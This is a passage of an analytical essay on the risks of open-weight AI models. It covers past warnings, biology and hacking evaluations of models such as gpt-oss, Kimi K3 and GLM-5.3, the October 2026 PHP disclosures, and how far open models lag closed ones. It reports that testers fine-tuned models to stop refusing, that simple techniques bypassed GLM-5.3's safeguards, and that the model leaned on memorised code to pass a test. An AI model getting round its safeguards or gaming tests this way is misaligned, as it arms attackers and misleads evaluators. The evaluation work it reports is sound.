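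The events of October don't settle the question for the other side either. According to *The Hackening*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, researchers used GPT-5.6 Sol, a closed model, to find the most serious of the flaws, which was in the programming language PHP. Mowshowitz agrees with Lambert that there had been no major damage by the end of the month. But in *AI #192* he attributed this to friendly hackers having carried out most of the important break-ins, and said "we are playing on borrowed time".

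### The harm that did arrive

However, Lambert wrote in his April essay that image models were already well past their first red line, because anyone can use open ones to make fake sexual pictures of real people without their consent. Kapoor and colleagues had reached a similar view two years earlier.

This warning came true while the one about fake news mostly didn't, probably because the image itself does the harm. Someone who wants to humiliate a classmate needs the image and a way to send it, and he already has a phone. Swinging an election with fake articles requires people to read them, believe them and vote differently, and a language model that writes quickly does little to bring that about. Lambert similarly says that disinformation "had different bottlenecks".

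One case isn't enough to establish a rule, but it suggests asking of any new warning how much work people would still have to do after using the model. A biological attack would still take a great deal of work, most of it in a laboratory. A cyberattack would take less, and much of that is computer work that a capable model may also be able to do. So the fact that the GPT-2 warning didn't come true should reassure us less about hacking than about fake news.

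Early caution didn't prevent the harm from image models. In 2022 Stability AI first offered its image model Stable Diffusion through a hosted service, intending to release the weights later. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) records that somebody leaked them 12 days later. It adds that serious research into a model's effects on society usually takes at least several weeks, and sometimes years, so there was hardly time to begin that research before the leak.

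A longer delay might have given legislatures and hosting sites time to write rules. But Stability AI meant to publish the weights eventually, and preventing the harm altogether would have required every company able to build such a model to keep it closed permanently. OpenAI held GPT-2 back for nine months, but the feared harm didn't appear even after others had reproduced the model. Neither case shows that a single developer's caution prevented harm. Mythos may turn out to be a better example of caution working, if the repairs defenders made during its restricted release partly explain why GLM-5.3 did so little visible damage.

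### What would count against an undated warning?

Some of these warnings were about a specific model, so they can turn out to be wrong. OpenAI's worry about GPT-2 did turn out to be wrong, as far as anyone could tell by the end of 2019. Wiblin's warning about Mythos is also about a specific model, but the warning remains untested because Mythos didn't leak.

Gopal and colleagues, by contrast, gave no date for the "future, more capable" models they warned about, so after each harmless release their supporters can still say that a later model will be dangerous.

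Years without a catastrophe are some evidence against a warning based on trends, but the early years are weak evidence because such a warning puts most of the risk later. Suppose a worried forecaster puts the chance of a catastrophe from an open model at 1% in the first year, 3% in the second and 10% in the third, while a sceptic says 1% every year. If three years pass without a catastrophe, an observer who started out undecided between them should still give the worried forecaster a 47% chance of being right, because she also thought a catastrophe in those years was unlikely. If her figures for the next two years are 30% and 50%, and those years also pass without a catastrophe, the observer's confidence in her should fall to about 24%.

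Other evidence can come sooner, such as a plateau in test results. A case also counts against the forecaster if an open model reaches the level of ability she called dangerous and no harm follows, even though defenders did nothing special. Lambert thinks GLM-5.3 comes close to being such a case, but it doesn't qualify because defenders had already spent months making repairs.

Past mistakes about when models would become too dangerous to release also matter. According to Lambert, many people expected text models to reach that point somewhere between GPT-2 and GPT-4. They were wrong, and each time they expected the danger too early. People who made that mistake should now either expect danger later than their instincts suggest or explain which obstacle to harm they overlooked last time and why it won't prevent harm next time.

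Forecasters can also make a vague warning testable by adding the usual lag to the date when a closed model gains the ability in question. *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks* assumes that open models will stay 6 to 12 months behind. *Open Questions On Open Weights*, an August 2026 essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, reports that the industry expects open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year, or by August 2027. But forecasters need to define "dangerous" before then, because Lambert says an open model had already reached the level of Mythos, and he and Mowshowitz still disagree about what that means.

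### What false alarms cost

Many supporters of open release see no reason to listen to the current warnings, because critics said that GPT-2 was dangerous, then that models like GPT-4 were, and now say the same about models like Mythos. The usual reply is that a false alarm does far less harm than a catastrophe. People keep smoke detectors that go off when they burn toast, because one warning of a real fire makes up for the false alarms.

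But alarms about AI can themselves do harm. The digital-rights group EFF criticised how OpenAI withheld GPT-2, without saying whether the decision itself was wrong, and warned of the risks of hinting at dangers without backing them up. Lambert thinks exaggerated talk about Mythos helped persuade the American government that it was a cyber weapon. He argues that if such talk led one country to ban open models, developers elsewhere would build the best ones, and the country with the ban would lose its influence over them, probably permanently.

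False alarms also reduce trust. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* (2026) describes a cycle of frightening reports about AI and quick debunkings that doesn't seem to be making anyone smarter. Its writers have spent much of their careers arguing against predictions of environmental catastrophe. In their experience, new risks usually turn out to resemble old ones, and the useful responses are more modest than either the people predicting disaster or their critics suppose. They still think criminals and governments can do terrible damage with AI.

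The loss of trust from false alarms weakens the smoke-detector argument. Suppose people heed a public warning 80% of the time, heeding a true one prevents 100 units of harm, and each false alarm makes people ten percentage points less likely to heed the next true one. Suppose also that a true danger is certain to come later. Warning about today's model then prevents 80 units of harm on average if the model is dangerous and adds 10 units of later harm if it isn't, so the warning is worth giving only if the chance of danger is above one in nine. The figures are invented, but they show why even someone who cares only about preventing catastrophe should avoid warning about every small chance of one.

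A developer can delay a release for more tests at much lower odds of disaster than would justify predicting one publicly. OpenAI tried to do this in 2019, when it called its decision an experiment and admitted that it might be mistaken. Much of the ridicule came from people who took the decision as a prediction of disaster.

*Open Questions On Open Weights* also gives few warnings. It argues that open release of the most capable models probably won't be sustainable in the long run, but it favors waiting for that to become clear over spending effort and political capital on a ban now.

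## How much harm can current open-weight models do?

The case for waiting depends on the claim that the open models already in circulation can do little extreme harm, which most people in this debate conceded in 2023. Evidence from 2025 still supports that claim for biological weapons, but it is getting old. The claim has become hard to defend for hacking, because the best open models can now build working attacks in tests and criminals are using AI against real companies. However, there is still little public evidence that downloaded weights, as opposed to AI in general, have caused serious damage.

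A model's ability to do harm, its misuse and the resulting damage each require different evidence. A test on a simulated network can show that a model is able to break in. An investigation can show that a criminal used the model to attempt a break-in. Showing damage requires evidence of its effects, such as stolen money, leaked records or a hospital that turned patients away.

### Biology and other weapons

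Before OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, its researchers tried to find out how dangerous a skilled attacker could make the model. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed that the attacker had technical expertise and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing, but couldn't build a model of this quality from scratch. Acting as that attacker, they made versions of gpt-oss that almost never refused a harmful request and trained them further in biology or hacking.

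The biology tests consisted of written questions. In some, the model had to find mistakes in laboratory procedures or supply practical knowledge that experts rarely write down. Another covered the stages of making a biological weapon. The researchers compared gpt-oss with three open models, from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, and with o3, a closed OpenAI model. OpenAI had judged o3 below its "High" threshold, the level at which a model gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat.

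The altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on OpenAI's own test of unwritten expert knowledge and did worse on OpenAI's other three tests. It was generally the strongest open model, but only slightly ahead on most tests. Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological abilities already available in open models without advancing the frontier.

The comparison with o3 offers limited reassurance. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risk, ran four further tests with OpenAI, and the altered gpt-oss did about as well as o3 on average. By then o3 was also no longer the OpenAI model of most concern in biology, because the company had been treating ChatGPT Agent as High since July 2025. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they may have missed the model's full potential, since their training data was limited and their tools were simple. OpenAI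 was also testing its own product, and the results contributed to its decision to release the model.

Written tests leave out the laboratory work, which Hong and colleagues tested in a randomised trial with 153 novices. Some could use AI models from mid-2025, while the rest had only the internet, a comparison group that the Llama 2 hackathon lacked. On the main outcome, 5.2% of the people with AI succeeded, against 6.6% of those without it, so the trial gave no sign that AI helped novices finish the work.

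But so few people succeeded in either group that the trial can't rule out a substantial benefit. If the groups were about equal in size, four people succeeded with AI and five without. By the standard formula, a trial of this size has an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if AI raises the success rate from 6.6% to about 22%. If AI had doubled the novices' chances, the trial would probably not have detected it. The result counts against the stronger fear that a 2025 chatbot could enable most beginners to complete the work.

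Neither study used a model from 2026, and open models have improved since. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) judged GLM-5.2, which Z.AI released in June 2026, similar in overall ability to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released in December 2025. GPT-5.2 came out five months after ChatGPT Agent, so an open model may by now have reached the level that OpenAI treated as High in biology, although overall ability is only a rough guide to skill in a laboratory science. Testing GLM-5.2 and its successors as Wallace and colleagues tested gpt-oss would give better evidence, and repeating the trial by Hong and colleagues with more people would give even better evidence.

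If an open model has reached that level, its refusals will offer little protection, because anyone who runs it can get around them, as CAISI notes in its full report on GLM-5.2.

Wallace and colleagues anticipated this, warning that even small open models might reach High if progress continued at a similar pace. A small model matters more than its test scores suggest, because far more people can afford to run it. Wallace and colleagues also called for ways to stop users from training a model towards certain tasks, and for more investment in society's defences against biological and other threats.

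There is less public evidence on conventional weapons and surveillance. Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* page describes simulated tasks in intelligence work and weapons development. Open models did worse than frontier models on these tasks, but often still showed abilities that Anthropic considers concerning. As with the biology tests, success on a simulated task doesn't show that anyone has built anything with these models.

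### Kimi K3

Wallace and colleagues found gpt-oss's hacking ability much less worrying. In five simulated computer networks, neither gpt-oss nor o3 completed an attack without hints, and extra training in hacking barely helped. Most failures came from managing time badly, mishandling tools or abandoning promising approaches too early, rather than from a lack of hacking skill. Developers were already working to fix such faults for commercial reasons, because they also make models worse at programming.

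Less than a year later, an open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. Moonshot launched the model on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. Between those dates, CAISI and its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), tested it together. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes two main tests.

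The first was ExploitBench, built at Carnegie Mellon University. It gives a model 41 real flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs code from websites. The model has to turn each flaw into an exploit (a working attack) and earns credit for partial progress. The highest level is arbitrary code execution, where the attacker can make the target computer run any code.

The second was The Last Ones, a simulated company network with about 20 machines. A human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete the attack. The table combines the institutes' results with the more exact ExploitBench scores from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

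| Measure | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24.4% | 32.2% | 76.2% |
| Full exploits in 41 tasks | 0 | 0 | 20 on average |
| Average step reached out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one of ten runs. The two best closed models had completed it in six and seven. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own if somebody tells it to and gives it a way in. They also list what made the test easy: nobody was defending the network, setting off an alarm had no consequences, and the designers had deliberately left a route through.

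A 10% success rate could be enough for an attacker who can keep trying, since ten independent runs at that rate have about a 65% chance of at least one success. But Wallace and colleagues point out that repeated attempts are a problem for an attacker who wants to stay unnoticed on a live system. Someone searching for flaws in a copy of a program on his own computer can fail hundreds of times without anyone knowing. The low success rate therefore protects a guarded network better than it protects widely used software.

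The gap between Kimi K3 and the leading US models also overstates how much better off a criminal would be with a closed model. UK AISI and CAISI tested the US models with their safeguards switched off, but ordinary customers get them with the safeguards on. Kimi K3's safeguards never stopped it from attempting an attack, so a criminal may find it more useful than a stronger model that usually refuses.

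The Decoder suggests one reason Kimi K3 was so much weaker at hacking than at other work. A US government adviser has accused Moonshot of training it on outputs from Anthropic's models. Anthropic blocks advanced requests for help with cyberattacks, so a model trained on those outputs would have had few examples of hacking to learn from. The accusation is unproven, and even if it is right, developers can still train models directly on hacking, as Z.AI was already doing.

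### GLM-5.3

Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in August. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company trained it to find security flaws by having it practise in controlled environments. Z.AI reported that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find known flaws, slightly above the score it reported for Anthropic's restricted Mythos 5. On ExploitBench, it reported 54.4% for GLM-5.3 and 78.0% for Mythos 5. Baptista and Chen noted at the time that nobody had independently verified these results, and Z.AI had an interest in a good score.

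In September, researchers at Anthropic published their own tests of GLM-5.3 (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*). They found that the model could build complete exploits without human help, the ability that had led Anthropic to restrict Claude Mythos Preview five months earlier. They judged that GLM-5.3's weak safeguards "significantly increase the cyber capabilities available to malicious actors", and added that defenders could benefit from the model too.

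*Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 produced a full exploit in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, and Mythos Preview in 56. The difference is too small to say which model is better. The article also reports that GLM-5.3 took control of the target program in 4 of 100 tasks on Anthropic's own, harder test, where GLM-5.2 and an earlier Claude model had failed every time.

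Anthropic's researchers also worked with the model to look for unknown flaws. In one session it found several in a browser and linked them into an attack that could read files from the computer of anyone who opened a malicious page, much as Epoch AI did with Firefox. A smaller version of the model, given public information about two known flaws, built an attack on Chrome for $20.40 in eight hours, with only 20 minutes of a person's attention. That person was a security researcher, so the result is better evidence of how much an expert can now get done than of what a beginner could do.

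Matching Mythos Preview does not mean matching the best closed models available when GLM-5.3 came out. In the Kimi K3 assessment, the leading US models built full exploits for nearly half of the ExploitBench tasks, while GLM-5.3 did so in 12% of attempts in Anthropic's tests. The two sets of tests may have differed in how long each model could work, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. CAISI found that GLM-5.3 trailed the leading US systems by about four months and was the most capable open model for hacking so far, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*.

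Anthropic sells closed models that compete with GLM-5.3, and in April it justified restricting Mythos partly by predicting that such abilities would soon spread. The report supports both Anthropic's business and its earlier judgement. In the report's tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time and never got past those of Anthropic's Claude, but somebody outside Anthropic should repeat that comparison before anyone relies on it.

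The finding about ability is better supported because testers with different interests broadly agree with it. CAISI doesn't sell models, although it belongs to a government that treats Chinese AI as a rival. In October the security firm Irregular ran GLM-5.3 through 13 simulated attacks based on real incidents. The model refused none and completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had completed nine of ten in a somewhat different test.

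In another test, Irregular planted flaws in open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that code the model remembered from training contributed to about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined. A model that remembers the original program can spot what has changed, but this doesn't help it find flaws that were in the original. Irregular had also seen closed models rely on remembered code. The finding casts doubt on scores from tests that use familiar code, but it doesn't explain the three completed attacks, which required the model to move between machines and recover from failed attempts.

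### Cheaper attacks, and live networks

In November, the security company A Security tried to avoid the memory problem by building new web applications for its test, each with 14 planted flaws. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* reports that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, an open model, found 93% of the flaws in every run. GLM-5.3 found 86% per run and was the only model to find each flaw at least once over three runs. None of the five closed models from Google, OpenAI and xAI did better.

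This is weaker evidence about attackers than the ranking suggests. Each model worked inside A Security's own system of four cooperating agents, which gave it 100 leads, so the model didn't have to find its way through a network alone. A Security makes such systems and gains from showing that its own works well with cheap models. DeepSeek cost $0.81 per confirmed flaw and the closed models cost $9.54 to $31.85, but those figures leave out much of the cost of a full scan.

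Another November experiment, by the testing company Vals, came closer to a full attack. In one scenario, the model had to break into a mock company network through a public website. In the other, it had to break into one company to reach another's network. The Geek's *DeepSeek сравнялась с закрытой моделью OpenAI в части задач по взлому сетей*, a Russian news report, says that a DeepSeek model completed 73% of the tasks on average and that Daybreak, which OpenAI offers only to trusted partners for security work, completed 81%.

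An attack cost $2 to $3 with DeepSeek and $17 to $46 with OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol. Rayan Krishnan, who runs Vals, thinks the low price gives defenders a strong reason to use open models, and that restricting access to closed models may achieve less than their developers hoped. Vals earns its money from testing models and benefits when a test gets attention, but it doesn't share Anthropic's or Z.AI's stake in which model does best. The more serious limitation is that the networks were simulated and the models were following multi-step instructions. Completing an average of 73% of tasks also doesn't mean that 73% of attacks succeeded, because a real attack fails if the intruder fails at any essential step.

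Metz reports in *A hacking competition shows the power of China's approach to AI* that the security company Tenzai used Z.AI's open models to win a three-month contest to find flaws in real systems belonging to government agencies, banks, hotels and airlines. This is some evidence that open models can help skilled people find real weaknesses outside a laboratory. The flaws went to people who could fix them, so this is also an example of open models helping defenders.

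### The disclosures of October 2026

Security specialists called October 2026 "Black October" because so many serious flaws and attacks came to light within days of each other. The most important involved PHP, the programming language behind an estimated 70% of websites. Under certain conditions, two flaws let an attacker run code on a website's server without a password and possibly take control of the site.

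Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws* (2026) reports that the security company Calif began an audit with OpenAI's tools on 30 July, at the request of the PHP Foundation, which supports the language. A Calif researcher found a way to exploit the first flaw on 11 August, and OpenAI's researchers did so the same day. Wiz, a security company owned by Google, found the other flaw independently. Accounts differ on how old the underlying weakness is. Tom's Hardware says the foundation had known about it since 2024, while Sundararajan, in *Black October*, says that people raised the possibility in 2004 but couldn't produce a working attack.

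The researchers used closed models. Calif worked with GPT-5.6 Sol, and Mother Jones' *AI helped find a critical bug affecting huge swathes of the internet* (2026) reports that a recent Google model was also used. On the public evidence, the PHP flaws were found without an open-weight model, so a ban on open release would not have prevented their discovery.

Open models could still have helped with the attacks that followed. Details of the flaws leaked on 20 October, and the foundation brought its fix forward to the next day. Attackers then had a description of the flaws and a huge number of unrepaired websites to target. Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, said that attempted attacks rose from thousands before the leak to millions afterwards. Governments took some of their sites offline as a precaution. We can't tell from Prince's figures how often the attackers got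 in or which models they used, if any. Older versions of PHP got no official fix, so some sites will stay vulnerable for a long time.

Other reports that month concerned actual crimes. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI-Driven Cybersecurity Issues Heighten Fears of "Hackpocalypse"*, a criminal used AI agents to break into more than 100 companies. Microsoft said that another hacker had used an AI tool called ARTEX to automate attacks on hundreds of organisations. The Center campaigns on the dangers of AI and has reason to stress such stories, but here it was relaying reports from Reuters and Microsoft. These reports are good evidence that criminals now use AI on a large scale, but they would support a claim about open weights only if investigators also established which model the criminals used and where it ran.

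An attack on refrigeration systems in French supermarkets is a weaker case. People speculated that AI was involved, but nobody has publicly confirmed it. Researchers at the security company Claroty used AI to build working attacks on the same systems in 28 minutes for about $6. Their result makes the speculation plausible but doesn't show whether the attackers used AI.

The closest known link to a maker of open models comes from Latin America. Mother Jones, citing The Information, reports that hackers used models made by Anthropic, Moonshot and Elon Musk's AI company to largely automate attacks on 400 financial institutions. Moonshot publishes weights but also offers its models as an online service, and the report doesn't specify whether the hackers used the weights or the service. If they used the service, Moonshot could in principle have spotted them and cut them off, as Anthropic could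 have. Their use of Claude, Anthropic's closed model, shows that a closed model's safeguards can fail and that the hackers had other help available without Moonshot's models.

### From misuse to damage

Google's Threat Intelligence Group, which tracks hackers, counts the flaws that attackers exploit. *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that the number of newly disclosed flaws rose from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August. Google saw attackers exploit only 0.23% of the flaws disclosed that year.

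A surge in disclosures can keep the percentage low even while attacks increase. Google recorded 141 exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025, so the monthly rate rose by about two-thirds. Neither the percentage nor the count measures the damage done, because a single flaw in a widely used program can expose thousands of companies.

Google thinks most of the increase came from flaws that were already public. When a company publishes a fix, attackers can study it to find the flaw and attack anyone who hasn't installed the fix yet. Google suggests that AI may be making this faster, but can't confirm it. In one case, defenders used an AI agent to find a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software. One group of attackers was exploiting the flaw within four days of the public announcement, and five more groups were within a week.

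Anthropic's $20 attack on Chrome belongs to the same category, since the model started from public information about known flaws. If an open model can turn the announcement of a flaw into a working attack in eight hours, a hospital that takes a month to install patches is vulnerable even if attackers never discover anything new. An open model can therefore be dangerous without reaching the frontier, if it is fast and cheap enough to produce attacks before slower defenders install patches.

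Google's figures end in August, the month Z.AI released GLM-5.3, so they can't be used to judge how the model affected attacks after its release. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (2026) reports that Google regards attacks on AI-discovered flaws as an early indicator, not an established trend. At the end of October, the cryptocurrency exchange Binance reportedly paused withdrawals because hackers were suspected of stealing billions. Lambert warns against drawing strong conclusions from the incident, since cryptocurrency companies have always suffered large thefts.

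The public record also probably undercounts misuse of open models, since their developers can't see how people use them. A victim's records may show that somebody tried thousands of passwords at inhuman speed, but not which model chose them. A large rise in crime committed with open models could therefore look, for some time, like a rise in crime committed with unidentified AI models.

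## How soon do open models match closed ones?

Investigators often can't identify which model a criminal used, but testers can measure how long open models take to reach a level that closed models reached earlier. Many forecasts about open models depend on how long this lag is and whether it stays the same.

### What the lag measures

The simplest way to measure the lag is to find the earliest closed model that scored at least as well as an open model on a test, then count the time between their releases. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used an index of hard benchmarks from Artificial Analysis and found that the open model GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.4, a closed model released 3.4 months earlier. But the best closed model by then, Claude Fable 5, scored 60 to GLM-5.2's 51. An open model can therefore be only a few months behind and still be much less capable than the best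 closed model, if closed models have just improved a lot.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, instead takes the best open model available on each day in a period and finds when the best closed model was last no better. It then averages this lag over every day, including the months when people are still using an ageing open model and waiting for the next one.

Epoch also starts counting from the last day the frontier was at the open model's level, not the first. Suppose a closed model scores 50 in January and another overtakes it in April. An open model that scores 50 in May is four months behind by the simple method and one month behind by Epoch's.

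The measured lag also depends on what counts as catching up. Epoch counts an open model as having caught up unless the closed model is better by a statistically significant amount. By that rule, the lag averaged four months between January and late May 2026. If the open model had to score higher, the lag would be six months.

A single model's lag can also vary by test. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 was about six months behind in overall ability, where it matched GPT-5.2, but only four months behind in hacking, where it matched a closed model from February 2026.

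### AISI's study of hacking

In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first analysis of how far open models lag behind closed ones in hacking. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro with earlier closed models and puts the lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025.

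AISI gave the models 70 short tasks, including finding flaws in software, attacking websites and breaking codes. Eighteen were suitable for someone with a technical background but little security experience, 25 for someone with one to three years in the field, 19 for someone with three to ten years, and eight for an expert with more than ten. Each model had five attempts at each task and could use up to 2.5 million tokens (word fragments) per attempt.

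At every level of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which were both four months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro, from April, did about as well as Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

The other main test was The Last Ones, the 32-step attack on a simulated company network that AISI later used for Kimi K3. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 as far as step 11 and then stalled, which put it level with Opus 4.5, released almost seven months before GLM-5.2. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had never been among the best closed models at hacking. This put V4-Pro more than seven months behind on this test, so the range of 4 to 7 months fits the best open model better than open models in general.

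AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence than the short-task results because it has only a few simulated networks. It also can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks the skill for the next step or because it loses track of a long plan.

The open models were much cheaper to use. AISI compared each with a closed model of similar ability on the short tasks:

| Closed and open model | Network run of 100 million tokens | Average task that both always solved |
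|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 | $85 and $46 | $15.17 and $6.12 |
| Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | $85 and $1.19 | $12.50 and $0.28 |

The task prices are the fairer comparison, because V4-Pro got less far on the network for its $1.19. All the figures use the developers' advertised prices, but AISI ran the open models through other companies, so the real costs may differ.

AISI did not try to get the best possible performance out of the open models, so it probably underestimated them slightly. Its 2025 figure comes from internal tests, which are harder for outsiders to check. But others have found similar lags. CAISI also judged GLM-5.2 level with Opus 4.6 at hacking. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes a study in which the research firm Lyptus used 291 tasks and found open models about 5.7 months behind closed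 ones.

A shorter lag doesn't necessarily mean a smaller difference in ability, because closed models have been improving faster than before. AISI measures progress by the longest hacking task a model can complete reliably, where length is the time the task would take a human. AISI estimated in November 2025 that this length was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 that it was doubling every 4.7 months, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*.

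At the older rate, a lag of eight months means that closed models can handle tasks twice as long as open models can. At the newer rate, a lag of five and a half months means they can handle tasks about two and a quarter times as long. These are rough figures from the middle of AISI's ranges, but they suggest that the gap in ability did not narrow even though the lag shortened. Defenders still have less time to prepare, and preparation time is AISI's main stated reason for measuring the lag.

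An attacker may be able to make up for a weaker model by letting it use more tokens. In the Lyptus study, raising GPT-5.3-Codex's limit from two million tokens to ten million increased the length of the tasks it could complete from 3.1 hours to 10.5 hours. That gain is larger than the estimated difference between open and closed models, and open models cost less per token. However, more tokens don't always help. GLM-5.2 stalled on the network even with a limit of 100 million tokens.

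### Why the general gap has not narrowed

Open models' lag behind closed ones on Epoch's general index, which combines many benchmarks, has not shrunk. It averaged three months from January 2023 to October 2025 and four months from January to May 2026. The gap in scores went from about 7 points to 8, but the 90% confidence interval for the later figure runs from 7 to 11, so the gap may not have grown.

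Part of the disagreement with AISI comes from timing. Epoch's second period ended in May, before Z.AI released GLM-5.2, and Epoch had no index score for DeepSeek V4-Pro, so the two models behind AISI's result didn't affect Epoch's. AISI also uses a shorter baseline, comparing 2026 with the first nine months of 2025, while Epoch compares it with almost three years.

Open models can also be expected to do relatively well at hacking, because their developers have concentrated on programming, which customers pay for and which requires some of the same skills. *GLM-5.3*, Z.AI's page for the model, says that it has the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that all its gains come from later training. Z.AI reports that as this training expanded, the model's hacking skills "developed faster than we expected". CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 fit this explanation, and they are the cleanest comparison because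 CAISI measured both the model's hacking and its overall ability.

Skills with less commercial value may get less attention. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that in September 2026 open models were about seven months behind closed ones on a test of reasoning about photographs of IKEA furniture assembly.

But the narrower hacking gap may already have widened again. In October, Barry reported in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that GLM-5.3 had reached the level of closed models from six to seven months earlier on Epoch's own hacking index. That index differs from AISI's tests, so comparing the two figures doesn't show that the gap has changed. Still, AISI's figure of 4 to 7 months was measured in mid-2026 and based on two models, so it may not describe a lasting trend.

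### A forecast for Mythos

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* says that Anthropic announced the model on 7 April 2026. If open models lag by 4 to 7 months, one would match it between early August and early November 2026. With the longer lag of 2025, the forecast would have been October 2026 to February 2027.

Both forecasts assume that open developers catch up with a sudden leap as quickly as with ordinary progress. AISI warned against assuming this. Its July study found that open models had kept up with closed ones as they stood in February, but AISI said the result did not predict whether open models would repeat the later jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

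Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about fifteen hacking benchmarks and puts Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. On that trend, closed models would have reached its level around November 2026. Open developers, at their usual pace of 4 to 7 months behind the trend, would have reached it between March and June 2027. Whether they match it by early November 2026 would therefore be some evidence of whether they can speed up after a leap.

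Axios reported that Z.AI announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and held back the weights for two weeks. Z.AI released them less than five months after the Mythos announcement. Kumari reported that GLM-5.3 nearly equalled Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, which tests whether models can turn browser flaws into working attacks. The forecast based on a constant lag was right on this test.

It did less well on attacks with many steps, as far as the published results go. The table compares Mythos Preview with open models on all three tests:

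| Test | Mythos Preview | Open model |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, full exploits in 410 attempts | 56 | 50 (GLM-5.3) |
| The Last Ones, average step reached out of 32 | 22 | 17 (Kimi K3) |
| CyScenarioBench, share of runs completed | 29.2% | At most 23% (GLM-5.3) |

The figure of 22 steps comes from The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end* and applies to an early version of Mythos Preview. That version completed the attack in three of ten runs, and the later version Anthropic gave its partners completed it in six. Kimi K3 completed the attack once.

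Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on CyScenarioBench, a set of 13 simulated attacks. The model completed three of them at least once, so its overall success rate could have been no higher than 23%. This assumes that Irregular ran each scenario the same number of times and used the same set for both models, which may not be true. Help Net Security reported that Irregular also said GLM-5.3's results followed a progression it had first seen in closed models with GPT-5.2, which was about eight months older.

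Barry's figure of six to seven months also supports this. If he was counting back from GLM-5.3's release in August, the model matched the best closed models of January or February, before Mythos Preview existed. The forecast therefore looks right for writing exploits but probably too early for carrying out whole attacks.

Anyone forecasting "Mythos-level" hacking also has to specify which skill they mean, because Mythos Preview's lead varied by skill. Epoch found clear evidence of a leap in writing exploits but not in finding flaws, which earlier models already did well. When the maintainers of curl tried Mythos Preview on their heavily checked software, it found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. The start-up AISLE claims that even some small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic used to demonstrate Mythos. Recognising a flaw may be easier than finding it in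 a large program, but open models may still have had little catching up to do in finding flaws.

Closed models have improved since April. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, describes a simulated network with stronger security than The Last Ones and no route deliberately left open by its designers. The two Astra models, with their hacking safeguards switched off, broke in on every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. A lag of 4 to 7 months from that report would mean that an open model can do the same between April and July 2027. If none can by the end of July, that would be evidence that the lag has grown.

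### What could change the lag

Training costs may eventually slow open developers, but so far these developers have needed much less computing power than the companies they follow. Epoch estimates that OpenAI used about 6.6 × 10^25 calculations to train GPT-5, though it calls that figure speculative. Moonshot used about one-eleventh as many to train Kimi K2.5, which came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored 148 on Epoch's general index, compared with 150 for GPT-5. By another speculative estimate, xAI used more than 80 times as many calculations to train Grok 4 as Moonshot used for Kimi K2.5, and Grok 4 scored slightly lower.

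Developers that follow the leaders save money because they know which abilities are achievable and can use methods that others have published. But if the largest closed training runs keep growing, even a tenth of their computing power could become too expensive for a company that gives its model away. Rising costs may widen the gap in general ability sooner than the gap in hacking, because GLM-5.3 shows that some large gains in hacking don't need a new base model.

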